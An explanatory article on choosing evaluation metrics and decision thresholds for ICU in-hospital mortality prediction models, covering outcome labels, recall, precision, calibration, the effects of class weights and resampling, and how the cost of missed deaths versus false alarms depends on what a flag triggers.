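# Choosing safety metrics for ICU mortality prediction: recall, false alarms and decision thresholds

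## What does an ICU mortality model predict, and what counts as a mistake?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose lives are in immediate danger, with constant monitoring and, where necessary, machines and drugs that support failing organs. An ICU mortality model uses measurements that staff take during a patient's stay to estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Doctors have had point scores for making such estimates for more than three decades, and researchers now also build models with machine learning, using the electronic records of tens of thousands of past patients. A hospital can turn the estimate into an alarm by choosing a decision threshold, the level of risk at which the software starts flagging patients. Unless the model perfectly separates patients who will die from those who will survive, any threshold produces missed deaths, false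 alarms or both.

Hospitals want mortality risk estimates partly because ICU beds are expensive and therefore scarce. Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) write in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* that a low predicted risk can support a decision to move a patient out of the unit, and a high one may call for further monitoring and care.

### Severity scores and the models that followed them

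The best-known severity scores are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), SAPS II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) and SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). All three add up points for abnormal findings, such as low blood pressure or poor kidney function, mostly from the first 24 hours. SOFA has a sub-score for each of six organ systems. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* compares it with its successor, SOFA-2. Britsch and colleagues object that most traditional scores use values from admission and do not follow the patient's later course.

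Machine-learning models replace the fixed points with a relationship that an algorithm learns from past cases. Many of these cases come from two American databases. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) contains de-identified records of 94,458 ICU stays at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2025) describes the other, the eICU Collaborative Research Database, as covering more than 200,000 ICU admissions at over 200 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The most common algorithm in this work is XGBoost, which fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

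### From measurements to a flag

*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026), a study of MIMIC-IV data, follows the usual sequence. The researchers used heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and three measures of blood pressure from the first 24 hours of each ICU stay. They calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value of each, which gave 36 numbers per patient, and added age, sex and the ratio of heart rate to systolic blood pressure. They trained the algorithm on four-fifths of the patients, and it then predicted the risk of dying in hospital, from 0 to 1, for each of the rest.

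The software then applies a threshold to the predicted risk. With a threshold of 0.20, it flags a patient whose predicted risk is 0.23 but not one whose risk is 0.17. A patient at 0.90 gets the same flag as one at 0.23, so the display doesn't distinguish them unless it also shows the predicted risk.

Mistakes about individual patients appear only when predicted risks are turned into decisions about whom to flag. A patient's survival does not make a predicted risk of 0.23 wrong. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks agree with observed death rates, about 77 of every 100 patients at that risk will survive. Flagging all 100 would produce about 77 false alarms, even though every probability was right. False alarms can therefore result from acting on moderate risks, and are not in themselves a sign of a faulty model.

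### What the label leaves out

To score the flags, researchers need a recorded outcome for every patient. Karim and colleagues take theirs from the MIMIC-IV field hospital_expire_flag. According to the MIMIC documentation, 1 means the patient died in the hospital and 0 means the patient survived to hospital discharge. Patients with a 1 form the died-in-hospital class, which machine-learning papers call the "positive" class.

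A patient who survives to discharge may still die soon afterwards. The same table lists hospice as a discharge destination, so someone who leaves for hospice care and dies two days later counts as a survivor. The MIMIC-IV stroke study *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* lists this as a limitation, because patients receiving only comfort measures had probably gone to hospice. In *Interpretable machine learning for in-hospital mortality prediction in ICU patients*, a study of traumatic brain injury, patients who moved to another acute hospital also count as survivors.

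A label of in-hospital death misses patients who die soon after discharge. When Johnson and colleagues added state death records to MIMIC-IV, the number of ICU patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. That increase overstates the problem because the database follows people for up to a year after discharge, and some of them will have died of something unrelated to the ICU stay. A 30-day window is fairer. *Trends in Discharge to Hospice After Critical Illness Among US Medicare Beneficiaries* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) covers 10.6 million older Americans who entered an ICU between 2011 and 2023. According to HealthDay's *2011 to 2023 saw rise in discharges to hospice after ICU admission* (2026), in-hospital mortality at the end of that period was 15.0% and 30-day mortality was 22.0%. So at least seven in every hundred patients died within 30 days but not in the hospital.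 If a model flags one of them, researchers using the in-hospital label count that as a false alarm.

The size of this gap depends on local discharge practices. Law and colleagues found that the share of ICU patients discharged to hospice rose from 5.6% to 6.8% over their study period. If two hospitals had identical patients but one arranged hospice care more readily, that hospital would record fewer in-hospital deaths, and the same model would appear to raise more false alarms there.

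Researchers keep the in-hospital label partly because it is available everywhere. *Body temperature as a dynamic host-response biomarker in sepsis*, which tests its models on eICU, uses this label because eICU lacks reliable information on deaths after discharge. Other labels can give very different death counts. Among the 9,786 German patients of Britsch and colleagues, 1,528 died in the ICU and 2,684 died in the hospital, so switching labels reclassifies 1,156 people. Their model uses a third label, death in the ICU within the next 48 hours, and updates its prediction daily.

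### How the prediction time changes who is counted

A model that needs 24 hours of data can only make predictions for patients who are still in the ICU after 24 hours. Karim and colleagues excluded 13,685 of their 65,283 patients, about a fifth. Of these, 13,502 had ICU stays shorter than 24 hours, 171 had longer recorded stays but a death time at or before the 24-hour mark, and 12 had no recorded duration. The exclusion is sound, because full-day summaries would otherwise mix patients with a day of data and patients whose measurements stop at death. But it means that recall, the share of deaths the model flags, doesn't count deaths in the first 24 hours, so those deaths can't lower it.

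Excluding short ICU stays also removes survivors, in far greater numbers than deaths. In *HQML-ICU*, Abdel-Aty, Kadry and colleagues (2026) excluded 412 patients who died within 24 hours and 18,943 who left the ICU within 24 hours, and they acknowledge that this tilts their sample toward longer stays. Of the 38,624 patients who remained, 12.8% died in hospital. If everyone in the early-discharge group left the hospital alive, including both groups would lower the death rate to about 9.2%. They also excluded patients with early do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care orders, because a death after such an order partly reflects a decision to limit treatment.

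The prediction time also limits which inputs a model can use. Coders assign MIMIC's billing diagnosis codes after discharge, so clinicians don't have them during the stay. Yet Ramadan (2025) found these codes among the inputs in 40.2% of the MIMIC studies that predicted outcomes of the same admission. A model built on the codes alone reached near-perfect scores, and "brain death" was among its most important codes.

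### The two-by-two table

Once the label, prediction time and threshold are set, each patient falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model flags them and whether they die in hospital. Suppose 100 patients are still in the ICU at 24 hours. The model flags 24 of them, and 10 of the 100 later die in hospital, including 6 who were flagged.

| | Died in hospital | Left hospital alive | Total |
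|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model's mistakes are 4 missed deaths (false negatives) and 18 false alarms (false positives). The standard measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who died | 10 / 100 = 10% |
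| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of patients who died that the model flagged | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Specificity | Share of survivors that the model did not flag | 72 / 90 = 80% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged patients who died | 6 / 24 = 25% |
| Number needed to evaluate | Flagged patients that staff must assess to find one true case | 24 / 6 = 4 |

The number needed to evaluate is the inverse of precision, and it relates most directly to workload on the ward. Here it is four, so staff assess four patients for each one who will die.

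Recall uses only the column of patients who died, and specificity only the column of survivors. Precision mixes the columns, so it changes with prevalence even when the model treats each group exactly as before. Writing *p* for prevalence:

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With recall at 60%, specificity at 80% and *p* at 10%, precision is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%, as in the table. Precision can vary widely with mortality, even within a single database. In the eICU data of Xu and colleagues, 22.1% of patients admitted after cardiac arrest died in hospital, against 0.7% of those with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. With the same 60% recall and 80% specificity in both groups, precision is about 46% after cardiac arrest and about 2% in ketoacidosis, and the number needed to evaluate rises from roughly 2 to roughly 46.

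### What happens when the threshold falls

Lowering the threshold never removes a flag. For example, every patient flagged at 0.20 is also flagged at 0.10. Each newly flagged patient either died, which adds a true positive, or survived, which adds a false alarm. The totals of 10 deaths and 90 survivors don't change, so recall and the number of false alarms can only rise or stay the same, and specificity can only fall or stay the same.

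Precision can rise or fall when the threshold is lowered. If the lower threshold flags 16 more of the 100 patients, 2 who died and 14 who survived, recall rises from 60% to 80%, false alarms rise from 18 to 32, and precision falls from 25% to 20%. If it had flagged only one more patient, and that patient had died, precision would have risen to 7 in 25, or 28%. In practice precision usually falls, because when a model ranks patients sensibly, a larger share of those with lower predicted risks survive.

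### How the newer models compare with the scores

Since every threshold gives a different table, researchers tend to compare models by discrimination, which is how well the predicted risks rank patients who died above survivors. The usual measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

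Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, reviewed ten studies covering about half a million admissions and found that the newer models' AUC-ROC was 0.04 to 0.19 higher than that of the conventional scores. They also found weaknesses in several studies' analysis or reporting, including missing details on validation and calibration, so the upper end of that range deserves some suspicion. In October 2026, Abdel-Aty and colleagues reported an AUC-ROC of 0.858 for XGBoost and 0.771 for SAPS II in MIMIC-IV, a difference of 0.087, which is within that range.

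It is less clear how much the learning algorithm itself improves prediction. For sepsis patients in eICU, Xu and colleagues got an AUC-ROC of 0.75 from APACHE IVa alone, 0.83 to 0.84 from regression models with a much longer list of inputs, and 0.84 to 0.85 from XGBoost with that list, so regression had already achieved most of the gain. Murray and Zhang (2025) likewise found that machine learning did not improve hospital mortality prediction over regression, whose AUC-ROC was already 0.84 to 0.86. Karim and colleagues did find a gap, with 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.80 for XGBoost, but they used little more than vital signs, and a flexible algorithm may matter more when there are few inputs.

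The advantage also varies by disease. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that chooses which records to read before it estimates the risk of death. Using the first 12 hours of ICU records, the system outperformed three severity scores computed at 24 hours, including SAPS II, in patients with brain haemorrhage or traumatic brain injury. In six other groups, including sepsis and pneumonia, the study found no reliable difference in ranking, though the system had 12 fewer hours of data.

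## Why can a model with high accuracy miss nine deaths in ten?

Accuracy is the share of all patients a model classifies correctly. When about one patient in ten dies, a model can be highly accurate while flagging almost nobody, because it classifies the survivors correctly. In the MIMIC-IV study by Karim and colleagues, the best model classified 89.7% of the test patients correctly at a threshold of 0.50. It flagged 97 of the 1,068 who died and missed the other 971.

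### Five models, one test set

Karim and colleagues kept each adult's first ICU admission. After the 24-hour exclusions they had 51,598 patients, of whom 5,339 (10.35%) later died in hospital. About 11% of patients had no blood pressure summaries, so the researchers filled in the median from the training patients. They split the cohort at random, with the same death rate in both parts, into 41,278 patients for training and 10,320 for testing. The test set had 9,252 survivors and 1,068 deaths.

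They trained five algorithms on the same inputs. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the estimates of many separate decision trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are boosting methods, which build trees in sequence. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings by AUC-ROC, so the tuning did not target any particular threshold. For the flags they used the conventional default of 0.50, which they warn is not an optimised clinical threshold.

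| Model at threshold 0.50 | Accuracy | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Recall | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 89.78% | 85 | 72 | 8.0% | 0.801 |
| LightGBM | 89.75% | 88 | 78 | 8.2% | 0.798 |
| XGBoost | 89.71% | 97 | 91 | 9.1% | 0.803 |
| Flag nobody | 89.65% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 89.10% | 152 | 209 | 14.2% | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression | 68.22% | 695 | 2,907 | 65.1% | 0.728 |

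A rule that flags nobody classifies all 9,252 survivors correctly. XGBoost classified only six more patients correctly, because it flagged 97 deaths but also raised false alarms for 91 survivors. Among the five models, the more deaths a model flagged, the lower its accuracy. The random forest flagged 55 more deaths than XGBoost but was less accurate than flagging nobody.

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, and the weights are the shares of deaths and survivors. With *p* again standing for prevalence:

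accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity

Recall contributes 0.009 to XGBoost's accuracy, and specificity contributes 0.888. Flagging every death with no extra false alarms would have raised accuracy by only 9.4 percentage points. A fall in specificity from 99.0% to 88.5% would have cancelled that gain.

A model that flags nobody becomes more accurate as deaths become rarer. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* (Kao, Wu and Yeh, 2026) covers 6,941 ICU admissions after open-heart surgery, 76 of which ended in death. On the 1,389 test admissions, SOFA and a similar score, the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score (OASIS), both had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of zero. Both scores still ranked patients better than chance, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.69, and a lower cut-off would have flagged some of the deaths. A small neural network had a lower accuracy,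 86.2%, but flagged about 12 of the 15 patients who died.

### Why few patients reach a risk of 0.50

A calibrated model's predicted risks average to the death rate, here 0.1035, which limits how many patients can have a predicted risk of 0.50 or higher. Even if everyone else had a risk of zero, the share could not exceed 20.7%, because 0.207 × 0.50 is 0.1035. Real risks are more spread out, and XGBoost put only 188 patients, or 1.8% of the test set, at 0.50 or above. Just over half of them died.

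Much of the spread comes from the overlap between patients who died and those who survived. In the whole cohort, the median breathing rate was 20.6 breaths a minute among patients who died and 18.2 among survivors, but a quarter of survivors had a rate of 20.7 or more. Because survivors outnumber deaths by almost nine to one, that quarter is about 11,600 people, while roughly 2,600 patients breathed that fast and died. A patient known only to breathe this fast therefore has a risk of death a little under 0.20. Several warning signs usually have to occur together before the risk passes 0.50, and most patients who die don't show that combination in their first 24 hours.

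A calibrated model is most accurate at a threshold of 0.50, because it then predicts the more likely outcome for each patient. A patient with a 0.40 risk of death is more likely to survive, so the model does not flag them.

### The price of a lower threshold

Karim and colleagues also reported XGBoost's recall, specificity and precision at lower thresholds. The counts below for thresholds of 0.20 and 0.10 are approximations calculated from those rates.

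| Threshold | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Deaths missed | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 | 91 | 971 | 9.1% | 51.6% | 89.7% |
| 0.20 | 464 | 935 | 604 | 43.4% | 33.1% | 85.1% |
| 0.10 | 778 | 2,530 | 290 | 72.8% | 23.5% | 72.7% |
| 0 (flag everyone) | 1,068 | 9,252 | 0 | 100% | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 flags 367 more deaths and 844 more survivors, or about 2.3 extra false alarms per extra death. Lowering it further to 0.10 flags another 314 deaths and about 1,595 survivors, or about 5 false alarms per death. Flagging all remaining patients would add the last 290 deaths, with about 23 false alarms for each.

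Lowering the threshold brings more false alarms for each additional death caught, because the added patients are at lower risk. About 1,210 patients had a predicted risk between 0.20 and 0.50, and 30% of them died. Of the roughly 1,910 between 0.10 and 0.20, 16% died, and of the roughly 7,010 below 0.10, 4% died. Each death rate falls within its band of predicted risk, as expected if the model is calibrated. The bigger weakness is that 290 deaths, more than a quarter of the total, were among patients with a predicted risk below 0.10. With these inputs, the model cannot distinguish those patients from thousands of similar survivors.

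Accuracy falls each time the threshold is lowered, from 89.7% to 72.7%, while the number of deaths flagged rises eightfold. A researcher who chose the threshold by accuracy would choose 0.50, which flags the fewest deaths.

### How logistic regression flagged 65% of the deaths

Logistic regression was the worst of the five models at ranking patients by risk, yet it flagged seven times as many deaths as XGBoost at the same threshold. It also had the best F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. This is because Karim and colleagues trained it with "balanced" class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more, but trained the three boosting models without weights.

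The training set had 37,007 survivors and 4,271 deaths, so balanced weights made each death count as much as 8.7 survivors, as though half of all patients had died. In logistic regression, this multiplies the predicted odds of death (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by roughly 8.7. A patient whose true risk is 0.1035 has odds of about 0.115, which the weighting raises to 1, a predicted risk of 0.50. A threshold of 0.50 on the weighted model therefore flags roughly the same patients as a threshold of 0.10 on an unweighted one.

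The fair comparison is therefore with XGBoost at a threshold of 0.10. At that threshold, XGBoost flagged 778 deaths and raised about 2,530 false alarms, compared with 695 and 2,907 for logistic regression. XGBoost did better on both, as its higher AUC-ROC would suggest.

The weights also made the logistic regression's predicted probabilities inaccurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. The weighted logistic regression scored 0.211, much worse than the 0.093 that would come from assigning every patient the same risk of 10.35%. XGBoost scored 0.080. Weights don't affect every algorithm the same way. The random forest was also weighted, but its recall at a threshold of 0.50 was only 14.2%.

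### What resampling does to predicted risks

Other researchers change the training data instead of the weights. Undersampling discards survivors at random until the two classes are equal in size. Oversampling duplicates patients who died. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates artificial patients whose values lie between those of two similar patients who died.

Random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE all raise recall at a threshold of 0.50 by inflating the predicted risks, as class weights do. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each and fitted logistic regression with and without the three methods. None of them systematically improved the AUC-ROC. In the simulations where 10% of people had the outcome, the corrected models' predicted odds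 were typically at least eight times too high, close to the ninefold increase expected from rebalancing people without and with the outcome from 9:1 to 1:1.

The same researchers also built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 0.50, the models trained without resampling had a recall of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Resampling brought recall to around 70% and specificity to around 75%. Lowering the original models' threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training data, gave about the same recall and specificity without changing the predicted probabilities.

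*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) resampled the training data to a 1:1 class ratio for ten clinical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients. One was the 48-hour ICU mortality model of Britsch and colleagues, in which only 4.6% of patient-days were labelled deceased. Across the tasks, the AUC-ROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

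The damage from resampling depends on the method and the algorithm. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five public data sets, none of them from an ICU. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The increase with SMOTE was small, but four of the five data sets had at most about three negatives per positive, so balancing them changed little. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* uses data with a prevalence of 11.4%, close to that of the ICU study. There SMOTE worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.130 for logistic regression and from 0.080 to 0.112 for XGBoost. Predicting the prevalence for every patient would have scored about 0.10, better than either model with SMOTE.

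Kao and colleagues also used SMOTE, and it raised recall in all four of their algorithms. They describe their calibration as "comparatively less optimal" and name SMOTE as a possible cause. That description understates the problem. Their neural network had a Brier score of 0.096 and their random forest 0.145, both much worse than the score of about 0.011 they would have got by giving everyone in the test set the average risk of 1.08%.

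Researchers can repair some of the miscalibration that resampling causes by recalibrating, which means fitting a correction on patients with known outcomes. Recalibration cut Liu's gap after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021 and removed the average overestimate in simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. However, Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully work. Even when it works, resampling and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if resampling has improved how the model ranks patients by risk.

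Some evidence suggests that class weights can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. Abdel-Aty and colleagues found that they raised the AUC-ROC of a hybrid model, which includes a simulated quantum circuit, from 0.852 to 0.871, while SMOTE raised it to 0.867. This is one unusual model at one hospital, and it is weaker evidence than the ten clinical tasks that showed no gain. But it is a reason to test the ranking with and without weights.

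### When the test set is balanced too

Resampling the training data distorts the predicted probabilities, but testing on an untouched test set will at least reveal the distortion. Balancing the test set, however, hides false alarms. Suppose Karim and colleagues had randomly discarded survivors from the test set until only 1,068 remained. At a threshold of 0.10, XGBoost would still have flagged about 778 deaths, but with only about 290 false alarms instead of 2,530, so precision would have been 73% instead of 23.5%. On a real ward with the original mix of patients, about three flags in four would still be false.

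Abdel-Aty and colleagues warn that an earlier XGBoost model for MIMIC-IV reached an AUC-ROC of 0.918 only with 1:1 downsampling, which they say inflates performance. They are right about precision, but downsampling probably does not explain all of that AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC depends only on how the model ranks deaths against survivors, and removing survivors at random does not change that on average. Differences in patients or inputs may account for part of the high figure.

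Oversampling before the data are split is worse, because copies or near-copies of test patients then end up in the training set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of prediction from medical images, includes a test on purely random data, where no model can do better than chance. Applying SMOTE only to the training data gave an AUC-ROC of about 0.5, but applying it before the split made the models appear to perform far better than chance.

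### Why recall alone is not enough

Unlike accuracy, recall doesn't favor models that miss deaths, but it means little without the share of patients flagged. Flagging every patient gives a recall of 100%, with 9,252 false alarms in the running example, and flagging a random half gives about 50%. XGBoost at a threshold of 0.10 flagged 32% of patients and found 73% of the deaths, more than twice as many as random flagging of the same number of patients would find. Logistic regression at 0.50 flagged 35% and found 65%.

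During development, Kao and colleagues chose their models' settings by average recall. With a fixed threshold, this can favour settings that overestimate every patient's risk.

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the number of predicted deaths can change without any improvement in ranking. The researchers gave the open-weight language model Qwen3-8B discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. All the patients had cancer and had left hospital alive, so this is a different task from predicting death in the ICU. The test set had 5,666 records, and 16.1% of the patients died.

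The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording of the question and 36% with another. Adding five other patients' summaries and outcomes before the question lowered this to 18% and raised accuracy from 75.1% to about 83%. But the examples made the model worse at telling who would die, and AUC-ROC fell from 0.858 to 0.818 with similar patients and to 0.809 with random ones. The model's answers also shifted with the number of deaths among the examples, even when those patients were unrelated to the one being assessed.

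The accuracy gain also disappears when compared with predicting survival for everyone, which scored 83.6%. Zhan and colleagues then replaced the examples with a threshold fitted to maximise accuracy. This gave 86.5%, higher than with examples in all 11 cancers, but the model predicted death for only 9% of patients. Accuracy rose at each step, while their averages imply that recall fell from about three-quarters with the question alone to about half with examples and about a third with the fitted threshold.

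### How precisely a test set measures recall

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on the number of deaths in the test set, not on its total size. For a recall of *r* measured on *n* deaths, the standard error is approximately the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's formula, which remains reliable for small samples and for proportions near zero. The last column is for a test set with 50 deaths, or about 480 patients at this prevalence, with the number of deaths flagged rounded to the nearest whole number.

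| XGBoost threshold | Recall and interval with 1,068 deaths | Recall and interval with 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.1% (7.5% to 11.0%) | 5 of 50: 10% (4% to 21%) |
| 0.20 | 43.4% (40.5% to 46.4%) | 22 of 50: 44% (31% to 58%) |
| 0.10 | 72.8% (70.1% to 75.4%) | 36 of 50: 72% (58% to 83%) |

A sample of 1,068 deaths is enough to clearly distinguish the recall at the three thresholds. If there were only 50 deaths, a measured recall of 72% would be compatible with missing anywhere from about one death in six to two in five. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many deaths.

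The cardiac surgery study had 15 deaths in its test set. Kao and colleagues report a recall of 0.795 for XGBoost, with an interval from 0.556 to 1.000, and 0.729 for the random forest, a difference of one patient.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set. Karim and colleagues drew their test patients from the same hospital as their training patients, so even the narrow interval around 72.8% does not show what recall would be at another hospital.

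## When is a missed death worse than a false alarm?

A missed death is usually worse than a false alarm when a flag brings the patient extra help, but a false alarm is worse when a flag could lead doctors to withhold treatment. Researchers who argue for high recall tend to assume that a flag brings help, so a missed patient loses a chance of treatment while a false alarm only requires a review by staff. Guo (2026) writes in *DT-ICU* that a false negative is "far more dangerous" than a false positive, which "mainly leads to additional monitoring or resource use".

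### What the argument for recall assumes

DT-ICU is a neural network that updates a patient's risk of death as new records arrive. Guo trained it on MIMIC-IV to favour recall, partly by rebalancing deaths and survivors during training. The rebalancing raised recall from 55% to 87% and lowered precision from 78% to 62%. For every 1,000 deaths, that means 320 more deaths flagged and about 380 more false alarms, or about 1.2 more false alarms for each extra death flagged.

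Almost anyone would accept that trade, but the number of false alarms per death caught can climb much higher. For the XGBoost model of Karim and colleagues, it reached about 23 as the threshold fell to zero. A hospital can't judge from the phrase "far more dangerous" whether 23 is too many. It needs a cost ratio, the number of false alarms that it considers as bad as one missed death. The ratio will be high only if the alarm leads to help that the patient would not otherwise get, the help works, and the review uses few resources and does no harm.

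An alarm adds nothing if staff have already acted. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, simulated alerts prompting doctors at two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec, to discuss treatment wishes with patients who were likely to die within a year. At one site, the simplest of their four models produced 456 alerts in a year, but only 4 identified a patient who died within the year and whose doctors had not already recorded such wishes. In an ICU, where nurses and monitors watch every patient closely, a mortality alarm may often repeat what staff already know.

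The help also has to change the outcome. The in-hospital death label includes patients whom no treatment could have saved, and missing them doesn't lower their chance of survival. Suppose one in five deaths in the running example was preventable, and the preventable deaths were spread evenly across risk levels. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 would then add about 25 false alarms for each extra preventable death flagged, compared with 5 for each extra death of any kind. Nobody knows the true share because the database doesn't record which deaths were preventable.

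The harm a false alarm does depends on what the review involves and what happens after it. It also depends on how many reviews staff already do, since too many false alarms can lead them to ignore true ones. The table below describes what the patients XGBoost misclassified at a threshold of 0.10 could face under four uses of the model.

| What staff do with a flag | The 290 missed deaths | The 2,530 false alarms |
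|---|---|---|
| Watch the patient more closely | Staff notice the decline later, perhaps too late | Staff do a review that finds nothing urgent |
| Give the patient priority for a scarce bed | The patient waits, or stays at a lower level of care | The patient takes a bed that someone else may need more |
| Discuss the goals of care | The patient may die without having expressed their wishes | The conversation comes early and may distress the family |
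| Consider limiting life support | Treatment continues until the patient dies | A patient who would have lived may die |

### Early warning and closer monitoring

The case for recall is strongest when a known treatment works better the sooner it starts, because a missed patient loses time. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the standard example. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents a framework for auditing clinical risk models and compares the harm of each error in three tasks, including sepsis warning and in-hospital mortality. For sepsis, it cites a study of septic shock in which each hour of delay before effective antibiotics was associated with a fall in survival of roughly 7.6%. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests, and makes staff more likely to dismiss the next alert.

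Roy and colleagues therefore recommend judging sepsis models first by their missed-case rate, which is one minus recall, at a fixed alarm rate. Fixing the alarm rate prevents a model from looking better just because it flags more people. Taseen and Ethier compared their four models this way, letting each flag the 10% of admissions with the highest predicted risk. Recall ranged from 26% to 37%, and precision from 44% to 63%. Since every model raised the same number of alerts, about six a day, the model with the highest recall also had the highest precision.

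Unlike a sepsis alarm, a mortality alarm doesn't indicate a particular treatment. It means that the patient resembles others who died, and staff still have to work out why. Roy and colleagues list several possible responses, including closer monitoring, transfer to the ICU and earlier use of drugs or machines that support failing organs. A missed patient stays at a lower level of care, and staff may recognise the decline too late to change the outcome. But a false alarm can do harm if staff respond with more invasive treatment than the patient needs. The usual argument that a missed death is worse than a false alarm is therefore most convincing when the response is light, such as an extra examination or more frequent blood tests.

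### Scarce beds

When beds are short, a false alarm can also harm someone other than the flagged patient. If a flagged patient takes the last bed and would have recovered without it, another patient waits. The two-by-two table records one false positive and leaves out the harm to the waiting patient. In the running example, prioritizing everyone above a threshold of 0.10 would include almost a third of the patients, most of whom survived. A group that large gives little guidance if only a few beds are free.

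Hospitals can also use a low predicted risk as a reason to move a patient out of the ICU, as Britsch and colleagues suggest. The important number is then the death rate among patients the model did not flag, which was 4% at a threshold of 0.10 in the running example. Those patients received whatever ICU care their doctors thought they needed, so the figure doesn't show that moving them out earlier would have been safe.

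A false alarm becomes the worse error if a hospital gives lower priority to patients who seem unlikely to survive, as it might in an extreme shortage. A patient wrongly predicted to die then loses a bed and perhaps their life, while a patient wrongly predicted to survive takes up a bed and dies anyway. The two policies therefore need very different error rates, so the same model with the same threshold would not suit both.

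A mortality model predicts who is likely to die, which is different from who would benefit most from an ICU bed. A bed does the most good for the patient whose chance of survival it raises the most, and that may not be the patient with the highest risk. Someone with a 0.90 risk of death may die with or without intensive care, while someone with a 0.30 risk may survive only with it. If the model flags the second patient and intensive care saves them, the confusion matrix still counts the flag as a false alarm.

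### Conversations about goals of care

In a goals-of-care conversation, clinicians ask patients or their families what they want treatment to achieve and which treatments they would refuse. A false alarm leads to this conversation with someone who will survive, and researchers disagree about how bad that is. Taseen and Ethier think it takes up clinicians' time but poses little risk to patients. Roy and colleagues consider a premature or overly intense conversation harmful to the patient. Both views are reasonable for their own settings. Asking a newly admitted patient about resuscitation is routine in many hospitals, but telling a frightened family in an ICU that a computer predicts death is much harder to take back.

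Taseen and Ethier also tried to measure how clinicians weigh the two errors. They studied 22,034 admissions between July 2017 and June 2018 and checked which ones had a code status order, a record of whether the patient wants resuscitation. Of the 3,773 admissions in which the patient died within a year, 2,599 had an order and 1,174 did not. Doctors also wrote orders in 5,049 admissions where the patient lived longer than a year, about 1.9 for every order written for a patient who died within a year. Taseen and Ethier infer that clinicians acted as though a missed patient was 1.9 times as harmful as a false positive.

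With that ratio, only two of the four models did better than usual care. The best one used 244 predictors, including diagnoses, and would have raised the share of dying patients with an order by 10.7 percentage points. It needed 5.4 alerts for each additional patient who benefited. The two weakest models needed almost 11, and under the 1.9 ratio the time they took outweighed their benefit. These results assume that every alert leads to an order, so real gains would be smaller.

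The ratio of 1.9 false positives per correct order is probably too low. It is an average over all the orders doctors wrote, and doctors with limited time presumably start with the sickest patients. The last patients they reach would then have a below-average risk of death, so the doctors are accepting more than 1.9 false positives for one more correct order. The method also gives the orders doctors already write a net benefit of exactly zero, which is odd for a practice the study wants to encourage. The ratio matters a great deal because, based on the published figures, the two losing models would break even with usual care at ratios of about 2.2 and 2.5.

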